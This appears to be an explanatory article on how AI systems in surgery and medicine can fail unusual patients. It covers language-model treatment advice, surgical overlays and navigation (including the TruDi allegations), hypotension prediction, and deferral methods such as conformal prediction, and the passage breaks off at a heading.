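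Anxiety is harder to interpret, because a patient who dreads an operation has a reason to weigh the options differently. If the models had responded to that reason, they should have recommended treatment less often. Claude's recommendations to treat fell from 24 with the neutral account to 15 with the anxious one, mostly because it stopped giving a definite answer. ChatGPT's stayed at 29, and Gemini's rose from 21 to 24. ChatGPT also recommended treatment significantly more often than the team in all four versions, so some of its users might have gone to their appointment expecting a brain procedure they did not need.

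Doctors might also change their recommendations when a case is reworded. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of general medical triage rather than surgery, accounted for this by looking only at cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewording. The physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while two open-source models lost 12.5 to 19.5 points.

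Adding real clinical information can also move a recommendation away from the clinicians' decision. In *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-4 recommended surgery for a 58-year-old with hip impingement from the imaging report alone. When they were also given the medical record, all three recommended treatment without surgery. The patient had the operation, and an independent assessment found it necessary. DeepSeek-R1 based its advice against surgery on a narrowed joint space, which is usually a sound reason to avoid keyhole hip surgery. But the narrowing was already in the imaging report from which the model had recommended surgery.

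*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models respond to a decisive fact. Turk took 224 cancer cases that expert teams had assessed and used software to change one fact in each patient's record, such as a tumour marker or a failed earlier treatment. He decided in advance how each change should affect the recommendation. For instance, if he deleted the record of surgery to remove the tumour, drugs meant to follow that surgery should become the main treatment. Another language model scored the answers, giving 1 for the right change, 0.5 for noticing the new fact without acting on it, and 0 for no change.

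When Turk added a failed earlier treatment to a case, the six models averaged between 58% and 87% of the possible score. When he added or removed an operation, the best model scored 17.2% and the worst 3.9%. Most models did better when they could look up sections of the record themselves, but the best score was still only 27.3%. The model that agreed most with the experts on the original cases ranked fourth of six overall at responding to changes, so measuring agreement with experts can fail to reveal this weakness.

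The 17.2% probably exaggerates the problem. Deleting an operation from one part of a record can leave the word "post-op" in another, and a model that reasonably treats the deletion as a clerical error then scores 0. Medical professionals checked 49 of the altered surgical histories and found that 29 made no medical sense. For example, Turk's software had added an operation intended to cure a patient whose cancer had already spread. Turk reports that the models still failed on the remaining 20, but that is about three cases per model. He also wrote the scoring rules alone, without review by an oncologist. A more convincing test would have surgeons rewrite the whole record consistently and agree beforehand on what should change.

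## Errors in guidance and monitoring during an operation

A surgeon who doubts a treatment recommendation can usually discuss it with colleagues before she operates. During the operation she may have only seconds to judge whether the software is right, and its output is often just a patch of colour on a screen or a number on a monitor.

### How an overlay reaches the surgeon

In keyhole surgery, a camera inside the body sends video to a screen, typically at 25 or more frames a second. Image-guidance software passes the frames to a neural network trained on videos that experts have labelled. For every pixel, the network calculates a probability for each structure on a fixed list. The software then colours the pixel to match the most probable structure and shows the result on the surgeon's screen.

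BJS Academy's *AI assistance in the operating room a step closer to reality* describes SurgFlow, a set of networks that can run at once. A research group demonstrated it in experimental operating rooms in Strasbourg. During gallbladder removal, SurgFlow recognises the stage of the operation, tracks the instruments, labels the anatomy and assesses whether the surgeon has exposed enough of it to cut safely.

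The network's fixed list of labels is a problem for patients with unusual anatomy. Suppose the labels are the gallbladder, the liver, the duct and artery that a surgeon cuts to remove the gallbladder, and "other", and a patient has an extra bile duct. The network might give that duct's pixels a probability of 0.55 for the duct to cut, 0.25 for the artery and 0.20 for "other". The software would then colour the extra duct as the one to cut. Unless the display shows probabilities, the surgeon would see the same solid colour as if the probability were 0.99.

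Navigation systems work from a scan taken before the operation. The software matches the scan to the patient's body, a step called registration, then tracks an instrument and shows its tip on the scan. Some systems instead lay a three-dimensional model built from the scan over the live video. Each step can fail in its own way:

| Step | What can go wrong | What the surgeon may see |
|---|---|---|
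| The camera records the tissue | Smoke, blood or a different make of camera changes the colours and contrast | Labels that flicker, vanish or spread onto the wrong tissue |
| The network labels the anatomy | Inflammation or scarring hides the borders, or a duct takes an unusual course | A steady label on the wrong structure |
| The software matches a scan to the patient | Tissue has moved since the scan, or earlier surgery removed a landmark | Structures displaced from their real positions |
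| The software locates an instrument | The instrument has bent, or something disturbs the tracking signal | The tip in a place where it is not |
| The overlay appears on the screen | Processing takes too long | Outlines that trail behind the moving picture |

A delay of a fifth of a second in the overlay can put an outline on a neighbouring duct. If the camera view is moving across the tissue at 20 millimetres a second, the outline will be 4 millimetres out of place.

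Accuracy averaged over a whole video can also hide a dangerous error. An hour of video at 25 frames a second contains 90,000 frames, so a network that labels 99% of them correctly gets 900 wrong. A surgeon could ignore these errors if they were single frames scattered through the hour, but 900 consecutive errors would last 36 seconds, which could include the moment when she decides what to cut.

### Gallbladder removal and the critical view of safety

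The gallbladder stores bile and empties through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery. If she mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it, bile leaks into the abdomen or backs up in the liver, and the patient may need major surgery to restore drainage.

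To avoid this mistake, surgeons try to reach the critical view of safety before they cut anything. It has three conditions:

- The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the cystic duct, the main duct from the liver and the liver itself.
- She has separated the lowest third of the gallbladder from the liver.
- She can see two structures, and only two, entering the gallbladder.

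The common bile duct does not enter the gallbladder, so a surgeon who has followed the cystic duct and cystic artery into it is unlikely to cut the wrong structure. But surgeons often do not reach this view, called the critical view of safety (CVS). Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026) also point out in *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* that surgeons' written reports of whether they reached it are inaccurate, which makes the reports a poor standard for judging software.

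The software often has the most trouble labeling the anatomy of patients whose surgeons most need its help. Severe inflammation can stick the gallbladder to the common bile duct and cover both with thickened tissue. In some people, a duct from the right side of the liver runs close to the gallbladder, where a surgeon or a network could mistake it for the cystic duct. Scars from earlier surgery can pull structures out of their usual positions. A wrong label is especially dangerous before the surgeon has finished exposing the anatomy, because she might stop looking. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports an experiment in which surgeons accepted 43 of 71 incorrect overlays.

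Software can also check whether the view is adequate without telling the surgeon which structure is which. Ahmed, Othman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery*, describe a network by Mascagni and colleagues that did this with a balanced accuracy of 72%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the network's accuracy on adequate views and its accuracy on inadequate ones.

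Suppose the network correctly identifies 72% of cases in which the critical view has been reached and 72% of those in which it has not. If surgeons believe they have reached the view in 100 operations but are wrong in 20, the network would warn them in about 14 of those 20 and miss six. It would also give about 22 false warnings in the other 80. A false warning adds a few minutes of dissection, a minor delay compared with the harm of a bile duct injury, but surgeons who find that most warnings are false may start to ignore them.

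Researchers have begun to test such help in randomised trials. Syfrah (2025) lists one in which software overlays green on areas that are safe to dissect and red on areas that are not. The trial's main outcome is how often surgeons reach the critical view, as judged by experts who do not know which operations used the software. This is a sensible measure because injuries are too rare for most trials to detect a difference in their rate. If three in every 1,000 patients had a bile duct injury, a trial would need roughly 31,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a halving of that rate. But an overlay could help surgeons reach the critical view in ordinary patients and still mislead them in the few whose anatomy is unusual.

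### Tests in other hospitals and difficult cases

Most software for detecting anatomy or instruments in surgery has had little testing outside the laboratory. Gorini, de la Plaza Llamas and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, found 51 studies of such software in abdominal surgery. The anatomy studies they highlight reported accuracies of 80 to 90%. Only six of the 51 tested the software during operations, and three reported external validation. Another 11 studies covered software that combines scans with live video or helps with navigation, and none of them had external validation.

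Newer projects use videos from more hospitals. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) describes a system that assesses the critical view during the operation, and draws on 377 videos from 17 hospitals. In *Computer Vision-Based Retrieval of Steps and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026), Sui, Egeland and colleagues collected 683 videos of gallbladder surgery from six sources and found that their software could still recognise the steps of the operation at new hospitals.

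That is encouraging evidence about differences in cameras and local habits, but less so about differences in anatomy. A network can use the clip applier in the picture to detect that a surgeon is clipping a duct. To determine whether it is the right duct, the network has to analyse the tissue, which varies more between patients than the instruments do.

Frames from one operation look alike, so a network tested on frames from operations it was trained on will seem better than it is. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy*, a study of stomach removal at four hospitals, avoided this by putting each hospital's videos in only one of the training, internal test and external validation sets. The external set had 721 frames, compared with 4,308 for training. Those 721 frames may come from only a few patients, and such a small group is unlikely to include rare cases.

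The same study scores the position of a label by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the label and the expert's outline overlap divided by the total area that the two cover. A common rule counts a label as correct if its IoU is at least 0.50. For a box of width w that is the right size but displaced sideways by a distance d:

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

This equals 0.50 when d is a third of w, so a label for a duct 6 millimetres wide could be 2 millimetres to one side and still count as correct. An error of that size hardly matters for a box around the liver but could matter a great deal at the edge of a duct. On the training frames, the stomach software's average precision was 0.937 under this lenient rule and 0.846 when the researchers averaged over stricter ones.

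The difficulty of the cases matters as much as the hospital where a system is tested. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of surgical training software, describes a study in which a system displayed anatomical landmarks to surgeons during gallbladder removal. The researchers concluded that it drew the attention of both beginners and experts to landmarks that help prevent bile duct injury. But all the cases came from Oita University Hospital in Japan and involved only mild inflammation, and each test video lasted 20 seconds. The study therefore gives little indication of what the overlay would show in a badly inflamed gallbladder. Researchers who include severe cases need to report those results separately, because overall accuracy can be high even when errors are frequent in a small group.

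Surgeons also misread anatomy without software. In the pilot study *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainees working without the system identified the surface of the gallbladder with only 62% accuracy. They were five or six years past medical school, and most had experience of dozens of gallbladder operations. Trainees who used the system identified the surface more precisely and chose safer places to start dissecting. The researchers add that less experienced surgeons often operate on inflamed gallbladders in emergencies, so an overlay that worked in those cases could be very useful.

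### A pituitary operation in London

In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London used an overlay while removing a large tumour from a 48-year-old man's pituitary gland. The gland lies at the base of the brain, next to the optic nerves and the arteries that supply the brain, and an error of a millimetre can cause blindness or a stroke. *Doctors Just Used AI to Perform Brain Surgery* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the operation saved the man's sight.

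The developers had trained the software on hundreds of videos of pituitary operations in which researchers had outlined the vessels and nerves. During the operation, it analysed video from a camera that the surgeons passed through the nose. It tracked their instruments, marked safe areas for removing the tumour, and showed where hidden vessels and nerves were most likely to be. The surgeons controlled the whole procedure.

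This kind of specialised training may have been important. *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI* found that general models that handle both images and text, some with billions of parameters, performed poorly even at detecting instruments in brain surgery videos.

The London team used such an overlay in a delicate operation and got a good result, but surgeons also remove pituitary tumours successfully without one, so the case does not show that the overlay caused the result. A single case also provides little evidence about safety. After one operation without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 such operations, the upper limit would be about 3%.

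The overlay's display of hidden arteries, which seems to be its most helpful feature, could put a patient with unusual anatomy at particular risk. The camera cannot show an artery behind bone, so the software has to infer its position from visible landmarks and from where arteries lay in earlier patients. If an artery takes a rare course, the overlay could mark a dangerous area as safe.

### TruDi and sinus surgery

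The best-known allegations of harm concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 Reuters investigation into what followed.

In the roughly three years before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between late 2021 and November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. One report describes a puncture of the base of the skull, and another a leak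 of the fluid around the brain.

Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. Both had surgery to widen a sinus opening with a small balloon, one in June 2022 and the other in May 2023. Both say that a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, was damaged. One patient alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. The other alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

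Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. It argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25 a year, but they do not establish that machine learning, or TruDi itself, caused any of the injuries. The number of operations is missing, and if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would hardly have changed. The FDA warns that its reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that they are not enough on their own to assign blame. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports.

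It is unclear whether the machine learning helped locate instruments. Acclarent said it identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concern the position of an instrument, which a navigation system can track without either function. To link the machine learning to these errors, an investigator would need the software's design and a recording of what the screen showed during each operation.

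The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) says that one version of TruDi's software could display the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong position. In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using curettes with the system until they had updated the software. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change", and its record does not mention machine learning. The recall concerned curettes, while the two lawsuits concern balloon operations.

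Neither the FDA records nor the Reuters report shows that the alleged errors happened because the patients were unusual. A software fault that shows the tip of an instrument in the wrong place can affect a patient with ordinary anatomy. The TruDi cases are therefore weak evidence that algorithms fail unusual patients, but they illustrate how little a surgeon may be able to check when the relevant artery is out of sight.

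### Recalls of AI devices

A study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which Reuters describes as roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* quotes the researchers' suggestion that the approval process "may overlook early performance failures of AI technologies".

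Their explanation is plausible, because the FDA does not require makers of most AI devices to test them on patients before sale. A maker can often satisfy the rules by showing that its product resembles an older one, even one without AI. But an AI device could be recalled for a fault in a battery, a cable or the instructions rather than in its AI. The remedy may be a software update, as it was for TruDi. The 60 devices also include products that have nothing to do with surgery. The count doesn't show how many recalls involved harm, or how many involved patients unlike those in the training data.

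Adverse event reports have the same limitation. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true share could be higher, because a surgeon who sees a wrong position on a screen may not know which part of the system produced it.

### Predicting low blood pressure

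The accuracy of monitoring alerts depends heavily on which moments the developers choose to test. The Hypotension Prediction Index converts the arterial pressure waveform into a number from 0 to 100, where a higher number means low blood pressure is more likely soon. The developers defined low pressure as a mean arterial pressure, the average over each heartbeat, below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute.

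Hatib and colleagues (2018), in *Machine-learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension Based on High-fidelity Arterial Pressure Waveform Analysis*, reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension 15 minutes ahead. They compared times before an episode of low pressure with calm periods when pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) argued in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias* that this comparison made the task too easy.

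To see why, suppose that a patient's pressure is 70 mmHg at 100 moments. It falls below 65 mmHg after 30 of them and stays at 70 mmHg after the rest. The developers' method would include the 30 moments as examples of approaching low pressure but leave out the other 70 moments, because 70 mmHg is too low to count as calm. In the remaining data, a reading of 70 mmHg always comes before an episode, so an alarm that sounded at that pressure would be right 30 times out of 30, compared with 30 times out of 100 in the operating room.

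Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked for the manufacturer, replied with an analysis of 2,022 patients in *Comparison of Differences in Cohort (Forwards) and Case Control (Backwards) Methodological Approaches*. They took measurements throughout each operation, including borderline readings, and checked whether low blood pressure followed. The AUROC for predictions five minutes ahead was about 0.92, compared with 0.96 with the original method. They concluded that the index still predicted low blood pressure well.

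The reply answers the claim that most of the index's accuracy comes from selection. But in the same analysis, the patient's current mean pressure alone had an AUROC of about 0.93. An anaesthetist can already see that pressure on the monitor, so the comparison gives little reason to think that the index's more complicated calculation adds much for the average patient.

Randomised trials of the alerts have produced conflicting results. Ahmed and colleagues describe the HYPE trial of 60 patients, which combined the depth and duration of low blood pressure into one score. A pressure 10 mmHg below the limit for six minutes of a two-hour operation would score 10 × 6 ÷ 120, or 0.5 mmHg. The median score was 0.10 mmHg with the alerts and 0.44 mmHg with standard care. *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-risk Noncardiac Surgery* (Maheshwari and colleagues,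 2020) reports a larger trial in which the median was 0.14 mmHg in both groups. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have come too late, that the treatment instructions were complicated, or that clinicians ignored the alerts.

The pilot trials in face and lung surgery also favoured the alerts. But in trials that compare alerts plus a treatment plan with ordinary care, the benefit could come from treating falling blood pressure earlier. A fairer test of the index would give the control group the same treatment plan and a simple alarm at a mean pressure of, say, 75 mmHg.

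Even a perfect prediction of this event might not suit every patient, because the limit of 65 mmHg is the same for everyone. A man with untreated high blood pressure may usually have a mean pressure of 110 mmHg. At 70 mmHg his pressure has fallen by more than a third and his kidneys may be getting too little blood, but this does not meet the index's definition of an episode. A small, healthy woman's mean pressure could fall from its usual 70 mmHg to 64 mmHg without harm, and an alert might lead her anaesthetist to give her a drug she does not need.

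## How a system can recognise an unfamiliar patient and withhold its advice

A fixed limit of 65 mmHg suits some patients and not others. A system could avoid some errors of this kind through deferral, which means passing a case to a clinician without giving advice. To do this, it has to identify from the recorded data the patients for whom its advice is likely to be wrong. Many of them will be unfamiliar patients, whose relevant features are rare or absent in the training population. Technical papers call such patients out-of-distribution.

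### Coverage and the errors that remain

Two figures describe how well deferral works. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a system classifies 1,000 scans and gets 40 wrong. If it defers the 100 scans with the most uncertain results, and 25 of the 40 errors are among them, it still answers 90% of cases (its coverage), and its error rate on those cases falls from 4% to 1.7% (15 of 900). If it deferred 100 scans at random, about four of the errors would be among them, and the error rate would stay at 4%. Deferral therefore reduces the error rate only if the system can rank cases by how likely it is to be wrong.

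Neither figure shows which patients the 15 remaining errors affect. The errors could be spread across all kinds of patient or all involve patients with the same rare disease. In the second case, if 20 of the 900 patients had that disease, the system would be wrong about 75% of them.

Developers have four main ways to decide which cases to defer:

| Method | Input | Calculation | Output | Where it fails |
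|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | The patient's data and the training patients' data | How far the patient is from the average or nearest training patients | A distance, with deferral above a limit | One decisive difference can get lost among many ordinary values |
| Disagreement among models | The patient's data | How much several models' predictions vary | A spread, with deferral above a limit | Models trained on the same patients can share an error |
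| Conformal prediction | A model's prediction and its past errors on a separate group of patients | Which outcomes are plausible, given those errors | A set of possible outcomes | The guarantee is an average and assumes that new patients are like the earlier ones |
| Learned deferral | Training cases with known answers, and a cost for deferring | A rule that trades wrong answers against deferrals | An answer or "defer" | The rule comes from familiar patients |

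### Distance from the training data

In the simplest version, the system measures how many standard deviations each of the patient's values is from the training average, then combines these into a single distance. Suppose the training patients had an average age of 65, with a standard deviation of 10, and an average body mass index of 27, with a standard deviation of 5. A 90-year-old with a body mass index of 17 is 2.5 standard deviations above the average age and 2 below the average body mass index. Her distance is √(2.5² + 2²), or 3.2, so a system with a limit of 3 would withhold its advice. More careful versions measure the distance to the nearest training patients, which can also reveal an unusual combination of ordinary values.

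A model may still predict well for a patient at a large distance, such as a 90-year-old. A small distance is more dangerous when the patient differs in one important way. If a model has 40 unrelated inputs that each follow a bell curve, the squared distance averages 40, with a standard deviation of about 9. A patient who is 3 standard deviations from the average on one input and typical on the other 39 has a squared distance of about 48, which is within the usual range. If her risk depends mainly on that one input, the system will give advice it should have withheld.

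### Disagreement among models

A developer can train ten networks from different random starting points and compare their predictions for the same patient. If their risk estimates range from 12% to 15%, the system gives advice, and if they range from 5% to 60%, it gives none. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that takes less computation, runs the patient's data through a single network many times, switching off different random parts each time.

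Sharma (2026) applied this technique to brain scans in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*. Two types of network sorted the scans into glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. Sharma ran each scan through a network 20 times, averaged the resulting probabilities and calculated their entropy. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one label and 2 when the four labels are equally likely.

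One of the networks was right on 96.2% of 1,112 test images. When it deferred the 5% of images with the highest entropy, its accuracy on the rest rose to 98.0%. By a rough calculation, the 56 or so deferred images contained about half of its 43 errors.

However, all of the images came from the same public collection. Sharma planned to test the network on unfamiliar images but had none, so nobody knows how it would classify an abscess, for example, which can look like a tumour but is not one of the four labels. The network has to divide its probability among those labels. If it gave 97% to glioma and 1% to each of the others, the entropy would be only 0.24, and the abscess would look like an easy case.

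The collection also had no patient identifiers, so slices of one person's scan may be in both the training and the test images. This could make deferral look more reliable than it would be for new patients. Similar overlap raised the score of an earlier version of the project to 98.9%, before Sharma kept near-identical images out of the test set.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers, which is larger when the model is less certain. It needs a calibration set, a group of patients with known outcomes whom the model did not learn from. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500 samples for this. With 500 surgical patients, the procedure could go as follows:

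1. The developers choose an acceptable error rate, called α. Here it is 10%.
2. They score each calibration patient by how badly the model did. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model predicted a 14% risk of a complication, the score is 0.86 if the complication occurred and 0.14 if it did not.
3. They sort the 500 scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 501 × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 451st. Suppose it is 0.70.
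4. For a new patient, the set contains every outcome whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 30%.

A patient with a predicted risk of 14% gets the set {no complication}. One with a predicted risk of 40% gets {complication, no complication}, because the system cannot rule out either outcome. If the threshold were stricter, some sets would be empty, because no outcome would fit well enough. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* describes the same kinds of set in prostate pathology. A simple rule is for the system to answer when the set contains exactly one outcome and defer otherwise.

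*Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology* explains that the score can also measure how much a new patient differs from earlier ones. Developers can therefore combine this method with a distance measure.

Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. If Y is the new patient's true outcome and C(X) is the set that the method produces from her data X, then:

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the new patient and the calibration patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds whatever the disease or the quality of the model, but a poor model produces larger, less useful sets.

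Researchers use "coverage" for both the share of cases a system answers and the share of prediction sets that contain the true outcome. Calling the second one "set coverage" is clearer.

A system can have high set coverage and still miss every case of a rare complication. If 5% of patients have a leak and every patient gets the set {no leak}, set coverage is 95%, which satisfies the guarantee. Developers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for patients with and without the complication. *Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level* took a similar approach, calibrating separately for each type of bacterium and for resistant and susceptible samples.

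The guarantee also lapses when patients come from somewhere new. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, tested four conformal methods on a different group of patients from the one used for training. The target was for 95% of the prediction sets to include the correct subtype, but the best method reached 85% and the worst 78%. The best method gave every patient exactly one answer, so the size of its sets gave no sign that the patients were unfamiliar.

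### Why the guarantee does not hold for each patient

Even when the patients are exchangeable, the 10% of errors can fall mostly on one group. In this invented example, 5% of patients are unfamiliar:

| Patients | Number | Set coverage | Sets containing the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 950 | 94% | 893 |
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 14% | 7 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |

The system delivers what it promised, 90% on average, but an unfamiliar patient's set is wrong 86% of the time. What she needs is a guarantee for patients with her own data x:

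P(Y is in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x

Mathematicians have proved that no useful method can provide this without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits the proof to Vovk in 2012 and to Lei and Wasserman in 2014. They showed that for an outcome measured on a continuous scale, such as blood loss, any method that did provide it would have to produce ranges of infinite expected length.

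*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the result in a form that also applies to yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose patients' data vary so finely that any exact combination of values has probability zero. A method that kept the individual guarantee for every possible population would have to include each possible outcome in its set at least 1 − α of the time, for every patient. With α at 10%, "complication" and "no complication" would each have to be in the set at least 90% of the time, so the set would contain both at least 80% of the time, even for a patient at almost no risk.

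No calibration patient has exactly the same data as the new patient. Even if everyone exactly like her had complications, the calibration data would look the same. So a method that assumes nothing about how risk varies between patients can protect her only by ruling out almost no outcomes. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion through a different argument.

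The theorem allows weaker guarantees. If risk changes smoothly with age and blood results, a method can approach the individual guarantee given data from enough similar patients. A hospital can also calibrate separately for a group defined in advance, such as patients over 90. Both options need data on similar patients, which the hospital lacks when a patient is unfamiliar.

### Learned deferral and a test on eye images

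In learned deferral, "defer" is one of the answers a model can give. During training, the developers penalise deferrals less than wrong answers. If the penalty is 10 points for a wrong answer and 1 point for a deferral, the best rule is to defer whenever the chance of being wrong is above 10%. A model trained this way can learn patterns of error that a general measure of uncertainty would miss. But it learns them from the training population, which contains few or no examples of the patients who most need deferral.

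In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) therefore expected uncertainty measures to cope better with unfamiliar images. They compared two learned-deferral models with five uncertainty measures, including a set of separately trained networks and Monte Carlo dropout, on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. If a method deferred the right images, balanced accuracy on the rest should have risen.

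On familiar images, both learned-deferral models did well at first, but one got worse after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. Small changes in the penalty for deferring also greatly changed how many images the models deferred. One model had learned to defer mostly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Patients with glaucoma may still benefit from seeing a doctor, but the model was no longer identifying its own errors.

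With three of the uncertainty measures, accuracy on the remaining images rose as the system deferred more of them, as it should. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy fell steadily. The same technique worked on Sharma's brain scans, so a hospital cannot assume that a deferral method will work on its own task just because it worked on another.

Wundram and Baumgartner simulated unfamiliar images by adding blur or random noise to the test photographs. Blur made little difference. With noise, only two of the seven methods still behaved well. The better one, SWAG, estimates a range of plausible network settings from the course of training and compares predictions from ten of them. The other produced uncertainty values so small that setting a threshold would be hard in practice.

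These results support the uncertainty measures, but blur and noise alter only the photograph, and a patient with a rare eye disease may have a sharp image. Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a camera that was not represented in the training data. None of the models classified these acceptably, so the researchers did not test deferral on them. A system most needs to defer in cases like this, so it would have been useful to know whether the uncertainty values rose.

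*Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), a study of deaths from sepsis, tested deferral on groups of patients from outside the training data. Removing the uncertain predictions sometimes, but not always, improved performance on the remaining patients.

### Confident errors about rare conditions

Deferral can fail even on familiar data if the model is confident in its wrong predictions. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that used intensive-care records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions a patient had. Their main model had an average AUROC of 0.739 without deferral. Deferral made the ranking slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.705 among answered cases, averaged over a range of deferral thresholds.

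Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration for patients who have the condition. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was about 2 percentage points across all patients, but about 49 points among those with the condition.

The 49-point gap does not by itself show that the model was poorly calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model can also have a large gap of this kind. Suppose a condition affects ten patients in 100 and nothing in the data distinguishes them. A model that gives everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated. But if the gap is calculated only for the ten who have the condition, the model was 90% confident that each did not have it and was wrong every time, a gap of 90 points. Much of the 49-point gap may therefore reflect how rare and hard to recognise the conditions were. The fall in AUROC may also be partly a side effect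 of deferral, which can leave very few patients with the condition among the answered cases.

Patients are at risk in either case. All ten patients in the example get a confident "no", so a system that defers its least confident answers will not defer theirs. Lechuga López and colleagues tried giving rare conditions more weight in training. This raised the average AUROC among answered cases to 0.764, but the improvement for individual conditions was rarely statistically significant. They used one dataset and did not test the method on unfamiliar patients.

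### Epilepsy treatment in Uganda

The most encouraging results come from patients whom medical AI has largely neglected. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied two cohorts of children, one of 332 and one of 367, treated for epilepsy at Ugandan referral centres. A language model read each child's clinic notes and proposed drug combinations from a list of ten drugs. Without local guidance, it tended to follow Western prescribing habits that did not fit the clinics.

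The researchers therefore had the model compare its suggestions with the doctors' prescriptions for 50 children from the first cohort and write itself instructions based on its mistakes. It revised these instructions 15 times. For each new visit, the system used five saved versions of the instructions and measured its confidence by how strongly they favoured the same prescription. The table shows how often its first choice matched the doctor's.

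| Visits answered | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 25% | 96% | 99% |
| Most confident 50% | 90% | 95% |
| All | 70% | 75% |

These figures imply that agreement in the less confident half was only about 50% in the first cohort and 55% in the second. The confidence score therefore separated easy cases from hard ones well, even in the second cohort, which had different clinicians and supplied none of the 50 training patients.

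A prescription that matches the doctor's may not be the best one for the child, as Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge, because doctors also have to consider which drugs are available and affordable. The researchers also chose the cutoffs after the fact. A clinic cannot know which visits will be in the most confident half until it has seen them all, so it would have to fix a confidence level in advance. At a level of 0.90, the system would have answered 33% of visits in the first cohort, with 94% agreement, and 40% in the second, with 96%.

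Children on several drugs may also have contributed little to these results. At first visits in the first cohort, one of the system's top three suggestions matched the prescription for about 90% of children on a single drug, but for only 31% of those on several. If most of the confident answers concerned children on one drug, the 95% agreement is a poor guide to how safe a confident answer is for the others.

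### Tests in surgery

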